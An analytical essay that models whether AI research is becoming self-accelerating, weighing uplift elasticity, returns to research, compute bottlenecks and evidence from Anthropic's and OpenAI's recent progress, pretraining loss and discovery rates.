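A single jump can look like a year of faster progress. *Better Models, Better Tools, or a Positive Feedback Loop?* (Zinner, 2026) recalls that Anthropic's earlier technical reports had suggested Mythos Preview was such a jump. A jump that comes from better software still uses up ideas, but a company that then returns to its old pace doesn't need ever more help from AI to maintain it.

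A jump combined with a steeper slope is harder to exclude. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that the scores also fit a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. According to dprkay, METR's evidence does count against a jump alone.

If the slope before Mythos was the old pace, a ratio of 1.63 means software progress is now nearly twice as fast. The required uplift would have risen from about 3.8 to 5.8 in the half-year since Mythos Preview. This is a rise, as in Cotra's argument, but the present uplift is little more than half of hers.

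Faster hiring could also have sustained the pace. The example company's non-AI inputs used to grow 2.5-fold a year. To sustain a doubled pace without a further rise in uplift, they would have had to grow 6.2-fold a year. If their growth had increased by less than that, uplift would still have had to rise, but not as much. Cotra assumes that the human workforce grew at roughly its old rate. METR considered headcount and still attributed most of the speedup to AI, but the researcher who named hiring as the biggest factor evidently disagreed.

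The objection about difficulty comes with a precedent. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread of short posts on the same forum, responds to METR's assessment by comparing Anthropic with OpenAI. In 2024, OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which it trains by reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step. The scores of its models then began to rise about twice as fast, and they kept rising at that rate. AI agents were too weak at the time for anyone to credit them with the change.

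Anthropic's scores show a similar break in late 2025, with a roughly straight line on each side. nostalgebraist asks why this shouldn't be the same improvement arriving later at a second company. In the growth equation, a new method of this kind would raise the constant c or open up a new supply of easy ideas. The pace could then stay doubled for a year without any help from AI, so we could not infer anything about uplift from how long the faster pace lasted.

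So the inference depends on METR's attribution of the acceleration to AI, which readers have to take on trust. If AI caused four fifths of the acceleration and a lasting improvement in methods caused the rest, the example company's uplift would still have risen, from about 2.7 to 6.7 instead of from 3.2 to 7.9. But if AI caused hardly any of the acceleration, we could not infer that uplift rose.

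People who reject AI as the cause of the faster progress still have to raise their estimate of the returns to research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that if progress sped up without much more research effort, then a given amount of effort must produce more progress than people thought. Higher returns would make an eventual feedback loop stronger.

### A steady pace is not a rising one

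Suppose all the assumptions hold, and AI's help to Anthropic has grown enough to keep software progress at double its old pace. AI has then become more useful at exactly the rate needed to stand still. This is the break-even case of the condition for acceleration derived earlier, with k as the present pace relative to the old one:

εr = 1 − 1/k

At a steady pace double the old one, εr is 0.5. At 2.5 to 3 times the old pace, Cotra's original range for software, it is 0.6 to 0.67, and at ten times it would be 0.9. Self-acceleration requires a value of 1, which no steady pace implies, however fast. This holds whatever the true value of r, because a company with lower returns needs a higher elasticity to keep the same pace, and the product εr is the same. If larger training runs also made AI more useful during the year, better software contributed less of the rise in uplift, and εr is even lower.

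Cotra's extrapolation needs more than a growing speedup, because the speedup already has to grow just to keep the pace of progress constant. She expects AI to speed researchers up more and more as capabilities improve, starting from a point where they may do in a month what used to take a year. If that acceleration compounds, she writes, a "naive extrapolation" implies superintelligence within a year. For the pace to rise, the speedup has to grow faster than it must have grown during the past year.

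The table shows how much the example company's second year varies with different elasticities. The company has finished its first year at double the old software pace, and its staff and computing power keep growing as before.

| Uplift elasticity (ε) | εr | Software pace after another year | Progress during that year, in years at the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 0.42 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
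| 0.67 | 0.8 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| 0.83 | 1 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| 1.25 | 1.5 | 13 | 4.8 |

The second row continues what a steady year implies. A forecaster who expects one of the lower rows needs a reason to think that AI's usefulness now responds more strongly to better software than it did on average over the past year. The equation allows the pace to become infinite within the year, but only if the elasticity exceeds about 1.4, more than three times the value in the second row. Superintelligence doesn't require an infinite pace, and two more years' worth of ordinary progress might be enough if it is already close. But how close it is can't be inferred from the doubled pace.

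A second measurement of uplift, not the length of the fast period, provides some evidence for a higher elasticity. In the earlier of Anthropic's two staff surveys, heavy users of Claude Code put their uplift at 1.25 with a model from September 2025. If uplift a year later was really 10, it rose eightfold while software, at double its old pace, improved ninefold. The average elasticity over the year was therefore about 0.95. With r at 1.2, the product is 1.1, just above the threshold.

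That calculation attributes all of the increase in AI's usefulness to better software, but some of it comes from larger training runs. The threshold that Cunningham and colleagues use, a gain of at least 15% per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, avoids this problem because it includes points from any source. dprkay gives METR's recent trend as 29 points a year. If AECI points are comparable to points on the public index, an eightfold rise over 29 points is only about 7% per point, less than half the threshold. Using the staff figure of 12 instead of 10 raises it to 8%.

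An uplift that started near 1.25 is also too small for AI to have doubled the pace at once in October 2025. With that uplift, the example company would have begun the year only about 14% faster than before. Either other factors caused the early part of the acceleration, as METR suspects, or the pace rose gradually and the straight line through the scores doesn't show the rise. If the pace rose gradually, progress really was accelerating, and Cotra's forecast would have more support than if the pace had doubled once and then held steady. The AI Futures Project estimates that AI contributed a factor of only 1.2 in May, compared with 1.7 in November, which suggests that AI's contribution rose gradually. There are too few models on the graph to tell whether the total pace rose too.

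Davidson, whose earlier work at Forethought modelled what happens after full automation, updated strongly towards AI soon automating its own research, because AI was both better at research and improving faster than he had realised. He updated only moderately towards an intelligence explosion, after examining three links of the feedback loop separately.

The first link, from more capable AI to more research labour, corresponds to ε. He changed his mind most about this link, because a moderate rise in benchmark scores had apparently produced a large rise in labour. The last link, from research effort back to capability, corresponds to r. Assuming AI caused most of the acceleration, he raised his estimate of r only slightly.

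The question between them is how far labour can replace experiments. Davidson thinks a doubling of the pace through extra labour rules out the strong bottlenecks that some economists had predicted, but not a shortage of computing power at three or five times the old pace, which he had always considered more plausible. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details. Davidson also mentions that some algorithms may only work, or only be discovered, at larger scales of training. Anthropic's training runs kept growing throughout the year that METR studied, so that year's record can't show how fast software would improve if they stopped growing.

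## Whether the returns to AI research are known well enough

The worked examples so far have mostly set r, the returns to research, at 1.2. A company can't learn r by measuring its speedup, so it has to take the number from studies of past research, and the choice of study can reverse the forecast. A company that has just reached a multiplier of 2 needs an uplift elasticity of 0.42 to hold its pace if r is 1.2. It needs 1.25 if r is 0.4, the bottom of Forethought's range, and only 0.14 if r is 3.6, the top.

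### How researchers estimate r

When the pace of software progress is steady, r is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, call estimating r this way the "naive" method and expect it to give only rough answers.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimate r for OpenAI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, OpenAI's spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. They give computing two thirds of the weight because it takes roughly two thirds of the research budget, so total input grew about 3.2-fold a year. Language-model software became about three times as efficient each year, which gives an r of about 0.96.

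Ho and Whitfill also estimate r for three fields of AI, measuring research input by the number of published papers. The table adds an estimate for chess engines from Epoch AI. The intervals are 90% for the three AI fields and 95% for chess.

| Field | Central estimate of r | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Reinforcement learning | above 1 | 0.38 to 2.71 |
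| Chess engines | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |

Three of the four intervals include 1, and the one for language models only just excludes it. Epoch AI also found central estimates of 1.6 for programs that solve satisfiability problems, a type of logic puzzle, and 1.1 for linear programming, but neither was significantly above 1.

The chess estimate uses the best data. Stockfish, an open-source chess engine, has a public record of how much each update improved its play and how many tests its developers ran on proposed changes. Epoch AI converts the gains in playing strength into the computing time they would save. Epoch AI gives this estimate more weight than the others, although building a chess engine may not resemble building a language model.

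For the other fields, researchers have only one average rate of software progress over several years. They start with a broad guess about r and update it on that single data point, so their estimate still depends heavily on the initial guess.

The measure of research input is also doubtful. Erdil and colleagues propose that such a measure should at least explain past progress better than the assumption that research effort has no effect. They report that often no available measure does.

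Research inputs are hard to measure partly because ideas cross between fields. Language models use residual connections, which pass information around layers of a network and came largely from computer vision, so a count of language papers leaves out that work. Measuring inputs by OpenAI's staff and computing budget leaves out academic research, whose inputs have probably grown more slowly. If the inputs that drove language-model progress grew only twofold a year instead of 3.2-fold, the estimate of returns based on OpenAI's inputs would rise from 0.96 to about 1.6.

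The measure of output matters even more. Cunningham and colleagues list several published estimates of how fast AI software has improved. The table shows what each estimate implies for a company whose research inputs grow 2.5-fold a year, as in the earlier examples.

| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in software efficiency | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining at small scale | 1.5-fold | 0.44 |
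| Pretraining at frontier scale | 2.5-fold | 1 |
| Pretraining, from a survey of many models | 3-fold | 1.2 |
| All stages of development, 2025 estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.4 |
| All stages of development, 2026 estimate | 10-fold | 2.5 |

Even a correct r wouldn't determine how quickly the pace changes. Chan and colleagues average the estimates for the three AI fields and calculate that, under full automation, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. In their average, λ is 1.40, so doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. That contradicts the usual view that researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. Ho and Whitfill concede that the data can't determine the exponents separately and hope that their ratio is more reliable. If λ is 0.6 and the ratio stays the same, the tenfold acceleration takes about three years.

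### Forethought's corrections

Forethought starts from an Epoch AI estimate of 1.4 for computer vision and adjusts it to describe AI researchers working on a fixed stock of hardware. The resulting value of 1.2 is close to 1.4 only because large corrections in opposite directions nearly cancel out.

| Reason for the correction | Size | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| More efficient training also makes AI more capable | × 2 | 2.8 |
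| Software also improves after pretraining | × 1.45 | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | × 0.75 | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger hardware to invent methods for | × 0.56 | 1.7 |
| Improvements get harder to find before full automation | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

The fourth correction is based on two measurements of progress in image recognition. Epoch AI found that training efficiency doubled every nine months. OpenAI held performance fixed and found a doubling every 16 months. Forethought takes the difference as a sign of how much researchers gained from moving to larger hardware, where they could find easy improvements that nobody had looked for.

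Without the first correction, the same calculation would give about 0.6, and without the fourth, about 2.1. Each of these corrections rests on one or two pieces of indirect evidence. Forethought allows for this by using a range from a third of the median to three times the median.

It also checks the result by counting only improvements that make AI cheaper to run, which avoids guessing what extra capability is worth. This gives an r of 1 to 2, which it describes as consistent with its main estimate. But the check omits the three downward corrections in the table. If those corrections apply equally to improvements in running costs, r falls to between 0.3 and 0.6, and an explosion would depend on gains in capability.

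### How far labour can replace computing power

Ho and Whitfill make a much larger correction than Forethought does for computing power that stops growing. In their simplest model, labour supplies a third of research input and computing power supplies two thirds. If labour alone grows by 1%, research input grows by only about a third of 1%. They therefore cut every estimate of r to a third of its value, which lowers the estimate for language models from 1.89 to 0.63. If Forethought used this cut instead of its own 25% cut, its chain would end at about 0.5.

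Forethought makes a smaller cut for two reasons. First, the most useful experiments are about as large as a leading model's training run, and companies can't run more of these than they used to because leading models have grown along with the supply of chips. Researchers therefore lose less than it seems when that supply stops growing. Second, experiments on improvements made after pretraining need less computing power.

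Both corrections treat the importance of computing power as constant, but it could increase as AI labour becomes abundant. The size of the increase depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which is how readily one input can replace another. If computing power becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour, a company that minimises its costs will use σ% more computing power per researcher. The inputs are good substitutes if σ is above 1. If it is below 1, they are complements, and a company that keeps adding only one of them eventually gains almost nothing.

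Suppose labour and computing power matter equally at the start, and researchers don't duplicate each other's work. If labour grows by some factor while computing power stays fixed, the pace of research is multiplied by

(½ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

The table shows the result for four values of σ. At a σ of exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of labour.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Labour × 2 | Labour × 10 | Labour × 100 | Unlimited labour |
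|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 1.40 | 2.8 | 6 | 32 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 10 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 1.46 | 4.3 | 30 | no ceiling |

When AI has only doubled research labour, the four speedups differ by less than 10%, too little for a staff survey or a count of code to detect. Yet one of these companies can never exceed a speedup of 2, while another can go from 1.46 to 30. The company with a σ of 0.5 gets most of its possible gain from the first tenfold increase in labour. After that, a further 10% increase in labour raises its pace by less than 1%. Its AI can therefore keep improving, and researcher uplift can keep growing, while its speedup multiplier hardly changes.

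A ceiling can also be too high to matter for some time. For the case in the second row, Davidson's essay *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* finds that unlimited superintelligent labour would make software progress about 30 times as fast.

The evidence from Anthropic weighs somewhat against a ceiling of 2, the lowest value. Cotra estimated that Anthropic's software progress was running at 2.5 to 3 times its old pace, so a ceiling of 2 is too low if AI labour caused all of that increase. It remains possible if much of the increase came from more computing power or better methods. A ceiling of 32 also remains possible.

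### Two estimates from the same four companies

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure σ directly in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*. They collected 27 observations, covering OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek in the years each was active between 2014 and 2024. They assumed that each company chose the cheapest mix of staff and computing power for the research it wanted to do. They could then estimate σ from how much computing power per employee changed as the relative prices of the two changed.

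Their baseline model gives a σ of 2.58, which means that labour and computing power are good substitutes. Their alternative model uses the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run instead of its raw computing power, and gives a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. If σ is 0, extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

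The difference comes from what happened to prices. Computing power became much cheaper relative to staff, and companies shifted their spending towards it, as they would if it could easily replace staff. But near-frontier experiments became more expensive relative to staff, because the leading models grew faster than computing prices fell. If the input is measured in these experiments, companies were spending a growing share of their money on something that was getting more expensive, as they would if they couldn't do without it.

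The two estimates lead to opposite conclusions about whether full automation would cause an explosion. With a σ of 2.58, progress accelerates if r is above 1, but with a σ near 0, it accelerates only if each software improvement makes the next one easier to find. In that case, a constant number of human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

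There are reasons to doubt both results. Controlling for the size of training runs completely changed the estimate, which shouldn't have happened if the baseline model were right. The alternative has worse data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training. That assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, so the estimate can't reflect how companies actually varied it. Cunningham and colleagues cite a separate estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computing for experiments in 2024. Getting the ratio wrong by the same factor every year would do little harm, but both estimates could be wrong if the true ratio changed over time.

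Another argument against a strong bottleneck is that computing power per researcher has changed by orders of magnitude without either computing power or labour becoming a hard limit on progress. If raw computing power and labour were strong complements, one of them should have become a limit. The argument is weaker if the relevant input is the number of near-frontier experiments, which may have changed much less.

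It's unclear whether researchers need such large experiments. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small training runs. But Whitfill and Wu show that a fixed ability to learn from smaller experiments doesn't remove the bottleneck. If a company can always learn from experiments a thousandth the size of its leading model, the experiments still grow as fast as the model does. More efficient algorithms don't help either, because they reduce the compute each experiment needs but also let the company train a larger effective model. To remove the bottleneck, AI would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments.

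### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

The threshold of 1 for r also applies only if doubling software efficiency doubles the amount of AI research labour. Under full automation, this is true if the software needs half as much compute to run, as in the chess data. But the computer-vision and language-model estimates measure how much compute it takes to train a model, and the reinforcement-learning estimate measures how much experience a system needs in order to learn.

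A company can use cheaper training to build a smaller model of the same quality. Halving a model's size typically cuts its training cost to a quarter and its running cost to a half. Each doubling of training efficiency then adds only half a doubling of AI labour, so the uplift elasticity is 0.5 and r has to be above 2. If the company instead uses the gain to train a more capable model, Forethought's conversion gives an elasticity of 2, and r only has to be above 0.5. The language-model estimate of r, 1.89, is below the first threshold and far above the second.

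Chan and colleagues assume an elasticity of 1 for gains in capability and say this may be questionable. They mention that even a very large number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius. If so, an improvement in capability could be worth far more than the same percentage increase in the number of copies.

Tadepalli builds his model around a similar objection. The standard equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore replaces r with two separate returns, and both must exceed 1 for AI progress to accelerate itself.

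Tadepalli estimates that research output per unit of computing power, on tasks AI can already do, grows by 0.92 a year in natural logarithms, and that research input grows by 0.86. Efficiency returns are the first growth rate divided by the second, which gives 1.07.

Capability returns depend on how fast AI is shrinking the share of research that only people can do. No public list of research tasks shows this, so Tadepalli infers it from METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of its growth to software. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, he estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining human work. Software progress alone would then shrink the human share by about two thirds a year. The remaining human tasks limit how much the automated ones can add to research output,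 so a smaller human share allows a more than proportional increase in output. On these estimates, capability returns are 3.45.

| | Baseline estimate | 95% interval | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| The lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it reflects the ranges he chose for the inputs. He is more confident that efficiency is the likelier obstacle, as it was the lower of the two in 80% of simulations. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

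Someone who looks only at the growing range of tasks AI can do would therefore be too confident about self-acceleration. But the efficiency figure may also be too high, because Tadepalli's model leaves out experiments that need computing power. The model also never reaches full automation, and it treats AI with better research judgement than any person as just more efficient AI.

### Ramez Naam's objection

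Ramez Naam, a technologist and science-fiction writer, argues that a mind twice as intelligent is probably more than twice as hard to design. If so, the problems facing a self-improving AI would get harder faster than its ability to solve them improved, and r in the growth equation would be below 1. For example, if difficulty rises with the square of intelligence and an AI works at a speed proportional to its intelligence, r is 0.5 and each doubling of intelligence takes twice as long as the last.

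Evidence from outside software supports him. Epoch AI cites an r of about 0.32 for the US economy as a whole, and its own calculation gives 0.25. The estimates for software are higher, but they come from decades in which hardware improved about as quickly as software did. Epoch AI suggests that faster hardware may have let researchers try more complex algorithms, so software might have progressed more slowly without it.

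The best reply is that the argument should compare difficulty with research output instead of intelligence. Intelligence has no natural unit, and a mind that is twice as intelligent on some scale could do far more than twice as much research. If output also rises with the square of intelligence, it keeps up with the difficulty in Naam's case and the pace holds steady, and if output rises faster, the pace accelerates.

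This reply allows for an explosion but gives no reason to expect one, since nobody has measured how research output rises with a researcher's intelligence. Ho and Whitfill also point out that changing the scale can support Naam's position. AI progress may have been much slower when measured as intelligence than when measured as effective compute, which would make r lower than the published estimates.

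### What would narrow the range

Cunningham and colleagues rearrange their test for self-sustaining acceleration so that companies could measure each part of it. They multiply three terms:

returns to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to software efficiency

Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product of the three terms is above 1. The first term is r, and the other two together make up the uplift elasticity. Separating the terms can also reveal a narrow acceleration, in which AI gets rapidly better at optimising algorithms but not at most other work. For that purpose, capability in the last two terms has to mean capability at AI research, which a broad benchmark score might not capture.

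Their conclusion that the feedback is still too weak depends heavily on r. If r were twice as high as they assume, the productivity gain needed from each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would fall from 15% to about 7%, and the recent average of 9% would be enough. If r were half as high, the requirement would rise to about 32%.

They ask AI companies to publish

- the computing power used to train each model since 2024, which would give a better estimate of software progress;
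- research spending on staff, experiments and running AI for research, with the growth of each;
- total research spending over time, with a price index that allows for falling computing costs and rising wages;
- the share of technical advances that AI produced.

No public data exist on how much computing power companies use to run AI for research. Leaving this out of research input can make estimates of r too high. For example, if a company's software efficiency triples every year while its staff and experiments grow 2.5-fold, r appears to be 1.2. But if the company also spends a fifth of its research budget on running AI, and this input grows tenfold a year, total input grows 3.3-fold and r is 0.92.

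Even with better records, it would be hard to tell from past data what labour could achieve alone, because labour and computing power have grown together for years. Ho and Whitfill therefore propose experiments, such as assigning computing budgets to researchers at random and comparing how much they improve the software. They also want to test whether algorithms that work in small training runs keep working in large ones, and to measure how much progress comes from better data.

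Even a simple version, in which some teams get a tenth of their usual computing power, could settle much of the disagreement. Forethought cites interviews in which AI researchers guessed that such a cut would slow them by 40%. Greenblatt's rule of thumb and Ho and Whitfill's spending shares imply much larger slowdowns. The table shows the weight each source gives to computing power, and what the language-model estimate of 1.89 would fall to if only labour could grow.

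| Basis | Weight of computing power | Pace with a tenth of the computing power | r for labour alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' guesses | 0.22 | 60% | 1.47 |
| Greenblatt's rule | 0.45 | 35% | 1.04 |
| Ho and Whitfill's spending shares | 0.67 | 21% | 0.63 |

Companies could also fix the computing budget and give some teams ten times as much AI labour, which would help to show whether a ceiling is near. Small increases would reveal little, because doubling labour produces similar speedups in either case.

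A short experiment of either kind measures how much labour matters today. To learn how quickly improvements get harder to find, a company would have to repeat the experiment as its software improves, or have similar teams work on older and newer versions of the same software. Ho and Whitfill add that testing whether results hold at the largest scale takes enough computing power for a frontier training run, which only a few companies have.

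## Whether a measured acceleration comes from AI improving AI

The four views disagree about how well anyone knows the returns to research and about what a rising pace of progress proves. A record of capability over several years can show that progress sped up, but more chips, more staff, a better training method or AI help with research could each produce the same curve. AI progress already sped up once, in 2024, when AI could do little to help its developers.

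### The acceleration of 2024

Epoch AI found the change in its capabilities index, the ECI. Epoch AI scored 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and kept the 17 that set a new record. It then tested 5,000 possible dates for a change of pace, fitting two straight lines that met at each date, and chose the date with the smallest errors, April 8, 2024. The leading score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it. The later pace is 1.85 times the earlier one, which Epoch AI rounds to a 90% acceleration.

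The evidence that the pace changed is stronger than the evidence for when or by how much. Two standard tests that penalise extra complexity favoured the bent line over a single straight one by factors of 13.5 and 5.7. But when Epoch AI resampled its data, the 90% interval for the pace ratio was 1.3 to 3.1, and the interval for the date was March 2023 to August 2024. The length of tasks AI can complete, as measured by METR, also grew 40% faster from October 2024.

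Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to early scores and checked how well each predicted the next six months. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of its four metrics: the ECI, METR's task length and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Across these three, the best fit was two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several smoothly rising curves fit nearly as well, so the data don't establish whether progress sped up once or is still speeding up.

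The fourth metric, an index of results from a coding benchmark called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at a WeirdML task and can't use outside tools, and recent reinforcement learning has not focused on that setting. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models appeared, so it may have missed a speedup in the trend.

The three metrics that sped up all rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. Companies can easily use reinforcement learning on such problems because they can automatically reward a model for each correct answer. Agreement among these three metrics is therefore weaker evidence of a general acceleration than agreement among three unrelated metrics would be.

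AI help can't explain a change of this size in 2024. AI would have had to make researchers about five times as productive to produce a pace ratio of 1.85, using the conversion Cotra applied to Anthropic and with software supplying two thirds of progress. But AI slowed developers down in METR's early 2025 experiment. Alignment Forum commenter matheus popst says the acceleration began at least 18 months before AI coding help started to speed up researchers.

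The new training method is a better explanation. Reinforcement learning had used little computing power until then, so companies could increase the amount many times over without waiting for new data centres. For this reason, popst suspects that the acceleration is temporary. A comment on the LessWrong post *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* similarly argues that once reinforcement learning uses as much computing power as pretraining, the first stage of training, the amount it uses can grow only as fast as total computing power. If the boost ended soon, it would have moved the long-run trend in task length forward by less than a year.

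The boost continued into early 2026. Epoch AI's newer scores are 150.0 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 158.6 for GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026, again a rise of about 15 points a year. Coding agents improved a lot during those months, but the leading score didn't rise any faster. nostalgebraist, who compared the separate speedups at OpenAI and Anthropic, notes that growth in the industry's leading score sped up only once. A second doubling of that growth rate would have brought it to about 30 points a year.

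### Other causes of a faster pace

If the constant c can change, the growth equation covers most of the rival explanations:

growth of g = growth of c + λ × growth of u + λ × growth of H − β × g

Extra staff and chips raise H, a better training method raises c, and AI help raises u. Someone who knows only how g changed can't tell which term was responsible, so each possible cause needs to be recorded separately.

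| Possible cause | Record that would expose it |
|---|---|
| Larger training runs | Computing power behind each model |
| More experiments | Computing budget for research in each quarter |
| Hiring | Number and experience of research staff over time |
| A new training method | The date each company adopted it, and scores of models trained without it |
| More computing power per answer | Scores at a fixed cost per task |
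| Training aimed at what benchmarks test | Scores on tasks that companies don't train for |
| Several years of research reaching one model | The date of each idea and of its first use in a model |
| AI help with research | The speedup multiplier at several dates |

Growth in computing power can be mistaken for better software. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many algorithms help far more in large training runs than in small ones. In his made-up example, one technique makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a much larger run 4 times as efficient. A company that only enlarged its training runs would seem to have improved its software. Davidson thinks the distortion is small if companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months, as he guesses they do, but he asks them to publish the data.

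Models can also score higher because they use more computing power on each task. A commenter on Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* suggests checking whether the cost of running the models doubles faster than the length of the tasks they complete. If it does, extra spending could account for the gains.

A shift toward the abilities that benchmarks test matters for feedback because AI research also needs abilities that are hard to test. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added open-ended tasks to its test suite in November 2026. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. If reinforcement learning mainly improves work that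 a computer can check, benchmark scores could rise faster while choosing a research direction stays as slow as before.

### OpenAI's pretraining record

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which OpenAI published on November 22, 2026, records how well the company's models predict text after pretraining. This measure, called pretraining loss or log-perplexity, doesn't depend on benchmarks. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, hopes developers will use it to set shared safety standards.

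Raschka (2026) explains the calculation in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. At each point in a text, the evaluator takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next, then averages the results. A lower score is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, which corresponds to a typical probability of 37% for the correct next piece (e^−0.99). GPT-4 scored about 0.91, or 40%. The OpenAI model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics scored about 0.76, or 47%.

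In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed a record of losses for 13 models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until the trend changed in February 2026, and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Their graph shows an unreleased internal model, but they left it out of the calculation. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to computing power, would suggest a slowdown.

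Loss and the ECI show progress speeding up at different times. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. The ECI's growth sped up during that time. Since February 2026, loss has fallen steeply, while the ECI has stayed on its trend. Comparing 2026 with the years before gives a pace ratio of about 7 from loss and about 1 from the ECI.

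According to Techkoll's Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR hypothesizes that the disagreement arises because models differ in how well they use extra output, the text they generate while working on a problem. A model that predicts text much better than its predecessor may therefore not gain as much on benchmarks, where models can work through a problem at length.

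Capability can also rise while loss barely changes. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, largely because of reinforcement learning. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which includes Anthropic's own loss curve, explains that loss does not capture the gains from this second stage of training. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov) estimates that, at a fixed loss, the ECI scores of open-weight reasoning models still rise about half as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall.

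None of this shows what caused loss to fall faster. In *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, gw (2026) criticises METR for leaving out an ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On gw's account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of human research in one go, and then used computing power it couldn't exploit before. gw doesn't claim to know that this is true but thinks other explanations have to be more convincing.

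The size of the fall is compatible with that account. Loss fell from about 0.91 with GPT-4 in March 2023 to about 0.76 by November 2026, an average of 0.04 a year, which is less than twice the rate before the break. If gw is right, most of the sevenfold ratio comes from when the improvements reached a model, and loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up the backlog. If AI help caused the break and keeps growing, the steep fall should continue.

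Pachocki writes that a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the recent one in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027. This suggests he doesn't think AI-made discoveries explain most of the decline in 2026. Raschka would like to see the same graph with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would show how much of the decline came from larger training runs.

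The sevenfold figure may also be too high. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into pieces, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the record doesn't correct for this. Longer pieces are harder to predict, so the change could hide progress made before the break. Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts that it is, but notes that OpenAI tested the models on only a small amount of text.

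### Discoveries outside the labs

If AI makes research faster in general, discoveries should come faster too. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush, August 2026) looks for changes in slope around January 2026 in public records of discoveries, and the results differ by field.

Reports of software vulnerabilities rose sharply. The maintainers of cURL, a widely used data transfer tool, disclosed 9 vulnerabilities in 2025 and 36 by late June 2026. For the encryption library OpenSSL, the count rose from 6 to 39 by early August. AI discovered at least 18 of those 39. The number of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit grew much more slowly.

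Mathematics probably sped up as well, though METR found this harder to measure. Researchers posted 743 combinatorics papers in July 2026, up from a monthly average of 368 in 2025. Mathematicians had been solving just under two problems a year from mathematician Ben Green's list of 100. In the first eight months of 2026, people and AI systems solved two more and half of another. As gw mentions, an OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. The case for an acceleration in mathematics is therefore stronger than it was in August.

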